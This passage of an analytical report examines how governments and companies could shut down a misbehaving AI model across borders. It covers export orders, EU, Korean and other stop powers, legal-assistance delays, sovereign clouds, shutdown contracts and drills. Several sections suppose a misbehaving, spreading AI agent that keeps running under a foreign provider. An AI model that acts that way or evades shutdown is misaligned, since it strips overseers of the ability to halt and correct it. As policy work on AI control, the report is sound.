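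The government's best reply relies on distillation, the training of a new model on another model's answers. If foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by questioning it often enough, giving them access resembles transferring the model itself. *Harvard Law Review* compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive on the wording of the rules, but judges often hesitate to overrule officials on national security.

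Congress has considered filling the gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items, which suggests most members thought the department lacked that power. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July. Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the bill could also change how the department treats access to AI models.

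No judge settled the question. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American legal technology firm with Canadian developers challenged the order. The firm sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The next company to receive such a letter could obey it, as Anthropic did, or fight it with a reasonable chance of winning. An official who needs a model stopped within the hour shouldn't have to rely on such an uncertain power.

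Even a lawful export order is the wrong tool for stopping a misbehaving system, because it restricts who may receive something without requiring that the system be shut down. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed on for Americans. The letter was also addressed only to Anthropic. AWS removed the model from Bedrock because Anthropic asked it to, and a company that had lost control of its systems, or didn't want to cooperate, might not have asked.

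Officials sometimes get companies to act without an order. In late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though Perez says it did so under protest.

### Forty instruments, seven with binding rules

Laws written for AI add little. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies that govern AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. He counted powers to order a halt, duties to carry one out, and duties to build in the ability to halt.

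| Instrument | Who acts | What triggers it | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Operators, developers, national authorities or the European Commission | Usually a risk or a breach of the rules | The system in use, or its sale |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | The developer | A licensee removes the system's ability to label AI-made content | The licensee's right to use it, within 96 hours |
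| China's generative AI measures (2023) | The service company or regulators | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct it | The content, or the service |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | The service company or regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a breach | The service |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system |
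| Korea's Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science minister | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The company's provision of the system |
| Vietnam's Law on AI (2025) | Developers or state agencies | A serious incident | The system |

The proportion depends on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop, and counting them as one would make it seven out of 28. Perez also left out general laws, including the export rules that Commerce used in June. More usefully, he found that none of the seven applies to the servers, chips or electricity that a deployment runs on, covers halting a system in several places at once, or specifies who may approve a restart.

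California and New York require developers to report certain critical incidents, and to tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But neither law gives the authorities that receive these reports the power to interrupt the model.

### The European and Korean powers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires any "high-risk" system, such as one used to screen job applicants, to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the person overseeing it bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The company that sells the system has to build this in, and the operator's staff use it, but no public official has the power to do so.

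The Act doesn't define a safe state, and a halt can be dangerous without one. In July 2013, firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive of an oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and shut down the engine, as the railway's instructions directed. This cut off the supply to the air brakes, which had been helping to hold the train. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. An AI agent that is stopped halfway through reconfiguring a water system could cause a similar problem on a smaller scale.

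Under article 93, the Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of work, such as Claude) to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue, so paying the fine could be cheaper than a long suspension, as under Lieu's bill.

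Article 93 addresses the developer, so it wouldn't directly bind a provider or a data centre. National authorities can also order corrective action, but the Act gives operators up to 15 working days to carry it out. If a firm sells a high-risk system under its own name, it takes over the legal duties for that system, even if the original developer still runs the model and is the only one able to stop it.

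Korea's power is closer to an emergency stop. Under article 60 of the older Korean act, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer or service company to activate an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the minister can only recommend that companies install the means to shut down, and the law doesn't designate a lead agency. Perez doubts that the power would work in an actual emergency. Korea's newer AI act mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into it.

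Regulators have moved faster under other laws. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later. The copies of the model kept running during the block, and Italians could still reach them through a service that made their traffic appear to come from another country.

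Aviation provides a more encouraging precedent. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, European regulators did so the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March. All three acted before investigators had determined the cause. But each regulator already had the power to ground aircraft and a list of the airlines flying them, while AI regulators mostly have neither the power to shut down a system nor a list of the providers running it.

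### Asking another country for help

Authorities traditionally get help from another country through mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to help with a criminal investigation. A prosecutor drafts the request, and a central office, often in the justice ministry, checks it and sends it abroad. Its counterpart there checks the request against local law, and a local court may have to approve it before police can act.

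Formal requests for legal assistance between countries take far too long for a shutdown. In 2013 a White House review group estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In 2014 the Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found that replies typically took six to 24 months. The procedure is also designed for criminal cases, usually involving an act that both countries treat as a crime. If nobody intended an AI system to go wrong, prosecutors may struggle to name an offence.

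The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has around 80 member countries, provides a quicker route. Article 35 requires each member to have a contact point available at all hours, and article 29 lets one country ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares a full request. A United Nations cybercrime treaty that opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 provides for a similar network. The contact points would be valuable in an AI emergency, mainly because they know whom to call locally. But preserving a server's data doesn't stop the server, and the person who answers the phone may have no power to shut it down.

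European governments have already agreed to shorter deadlines for electronic evidence. Since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a service provider in another member state to hand it over within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The order goes to the provider without first passing through the other country's justice ministry. A similar rule could cover emergency shutdowns of AI systems, but governments would find it harder to accept because a shutdown can interrupt business in a way that handing over a copy of data does not.

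China is not a party to the Budapest Convention, and its Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. But the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents. Either side could use such a channel to warn the other, share the signs of a spreading system, or explain that an attack was not deliberate, a message the officials in RAND's exercise badly needed.

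A channel like this can carry only requests. If copies were running in China, Chinese officials would have to be persuaded to use their own powers, and they would need evidence, which American companies might not want to share. They would also have to answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Regular test calls about minor incidents would make it more likely that someone answers during a serious one.

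### The 40 copies in another country

In the hypothetical deployment, the company's own 360 copies stop 70 minutes after the first warning, but the licensee's 40 copies on provider C are still running. Suppose the licensee, which agreed to help in earlier versions of the example, now refuses because it sees nothing wrong in its own logs.

The company decides to stop the system after 60 minutes and gets the licensee's refusal after 90. It then needs a way to make provider C act. Once C agrees or receives an order, it takes 10 minutes to suspend the account and end the copies. The times in the second column are assumptions, except the last, which uses the American average.

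| Route to provider C | Time the route takes | Stop time after the warning | Running time on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension clause that C has already signed | 1 hour | 2 h 40 min | 107 copy-hours |
| C's ordinary process for abuse complaints | 1 day | 25 h 40 min | 1,027 copy-hours |
| Emergency order from a regulator in C's country | 2 days | 49 h 40 min | 1,987 copy-hours |
| Injunction from a court in C's country | 5 days | 121 h 40 min | 4,867 copy-hours |
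| Mutual legal assistance | 10 months | About 10 months | About 292,000 copy-hours |

Trying the routes one after another would be a mistake. A company that waited a day for the abuse desk, two days for the regulator and five for the court would get an order only after eight days. If it started all three at once, the time needed to stop the system would depend on the quickest route that worked.

The first row requires a contract between two companies that would otherwise have no relationship, since C's customer is the licensee. Leases would be faster still, at 76 minutes in the earlier calculation, and no judge or foreign official would need to act. The licensee could still object that it had paid for a service and lost it without a hearing, so the licence would have to state clearly when the company may let the leases expire.

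### Clouds built to resist a foreign order

Some customers are paying for sovereign clouds, which local staff can keep running under local law even if a foreign government orders the parent company to cut them off.

European interest in these clouds grew after President Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025. The Associated Press reported that the prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not suspended services to the court itself, but many European officials concluded that Washington could switch off their software.

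That April, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost in court. AWS opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own log-in and billing systems and staff who live in the EU. AWS designed this cloud to keep working if cut off from the rest of the company, and gave its European staff access to a copy of the source code.

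These are reasonable protections for a hospital or a tax office, but each would slow an American order to stop an AI model. The June withdrawal reached Stockholm easily because Stockholm is an ordinary AWS region. If the same model had run in a disconnected sovereign cloud, AWS's American staff might have had no way to remove it, and the European staff might have questioned whether they should. Microsoft's promise to fight such orders in court applies both to political orders and to those issued in a genuine emergency, and nobody may be able to tell which kind an order is in the first hours.

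The conflict is easier to manage if sovereignty means that a local authority controls the shutdown, rather than that nobody does. A European regulator could have the power to halt models in a European sovereign cloud and a duty to consider evidence from abroad within an hour or two. This would protect customers from a foreign government acting alone and give responders a single office to convince.

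Governments could share control of leases in a similar way. If the three renewal services described earlier were in the United States, the EU and a third country, at least two governments would have to close the services on their territory to stop the copies. The drawback is that a government that was right about the danger could not stop the copies until it had persuaded another.

### Contracts and orders to prepare in advance

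The developer, the licensee and the provider should sign a single shutdown agreement before the licensee receives the weights. California's 96-hour rule is a useful model in one respect, since it obliges the developer to withdraw the licence and separately obliges the licensee to stop. Ninety-six hours is much too long for an emergency, however, and the rule doesn't bind the provider. A three-party agreement could require:

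- the licensee to stop every copy within 30 minutes of a valid notice, including copies that its own customers run;
- the provider to suspend the licensee's account within an hour if the copies are still running;
- all three to treat stored weights and backups as locked until they agree on a restart;
- the licensee to argue about whether the stop was justified afterwards, while the copies stay off.

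The agreement also has to define a valid notice, or the companies will argue about it when they need to act. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for flaws in a model's safeguards. The scale scores how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the flaw works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says it would begin mitigating the most severe flaws as soon as it had confirmed their severity. An agreed score could have shortened June's dispute. A comparable scale for misbehaving agents would be harder to write, because nobody may know at first what the agent can do.

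Without protection from liability, a provider has good reason to delay a shutdown. Suppose the alarm has a 30% chance of being real, and the licensee would claim $20 million for a wrongful suspension. Stopping would cost the provider an expected $14 million (0.7 × $20 million), while most of the damage from waiting would fall on other people. The developer could promise to cover such claims, which would also discourage the developer from sending careless notices. For orders from officials, a law could protect any company that obeys in good faith. American law already protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith, but nobody has tested whether this protection covers switching off an AI model.

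Officials can draft most of an order before they need it. The draft should leave blanks for the model, accounts and regions, and be ready in the languages and legal forms of the main countries involved. Perez recommends that emergency orders go directly to those who control the infrastructure, state reasons, limit disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are necessary.

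An order also needs to be specific. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension, criticising a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" that assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. An order to stop every copy of every model from one company might meet the same objection, and a spreading system would keep spreading while officials wrote a new order.

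Each company and agency should name at least two people who can act on an order at any hour, and they should exchange ways to verify that a message is genuine. Providers should include their lawyers among these contacts, since an engineer who receives an unfamiliar legal document at 3 a.m. will probably call one.

The agreement should specify what evidence to keep, because a provider that suspends an account may otherwise delete the account's contents on its normal schedule. AWS promised to preserve Parler's data when it closed the account. For an AI system, the companies should save the logs, the weights and, where possible, the contents of memory before the machines shut down. Customers need records too. Greenberg Traurig advised companies in June to document when they stopped using the two models and what they switched to, and to check whether another supplier might still be sending their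 requests to a suspended model.

A shutdown agreement should state in writing, before any shutdown, the conditions for restarting. US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. They didn't set a return date, and each aircraft could fly again only after its airline had made specified changes. Fable 5's return followed a looser version of this pattern. According to Mayer Brown, a second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Nobody had said in advance what Anthropic would have to prove. When several companies and countries are involved, the agreement should also name one body to certify the fix, so that a licensee can't restart its copies because a more lenient regulator has approved them.

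### A drill that crosses borders

The participants could test these arrangements without an emergency. A developer would place a few harmless copies in a licensee's account at a foreign provider, tell the licensee to refuse the first request, and send the provider a genuine notice on a weekend night. Observers would record when somebody read the notice, when the provider accepted it as valid, when its lawyers agreed, and when the last copy stopped. Regulators could issue a real order that applied only to the test copies.

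Each combination of provider and country would need its own test, because the system is still running until the slowest one stops. If a deployment has five combinations and each has an independent 95% chance of stopping within two hours, the chance that all five stop in time is about 77%. To raise that to 95%, each would need about a 99% chance.

If notices regularly stopped copies abroad within two or three hours, including copies at a sovereign cloud and copies run by an unwilling licensee, borders would no longer be the main obstacle to stopping copies with a known host. If providers' engineers were ready in minutes but their lawyers took days, better stop commands would make little difference, and the companies should rewrite their contracts first.
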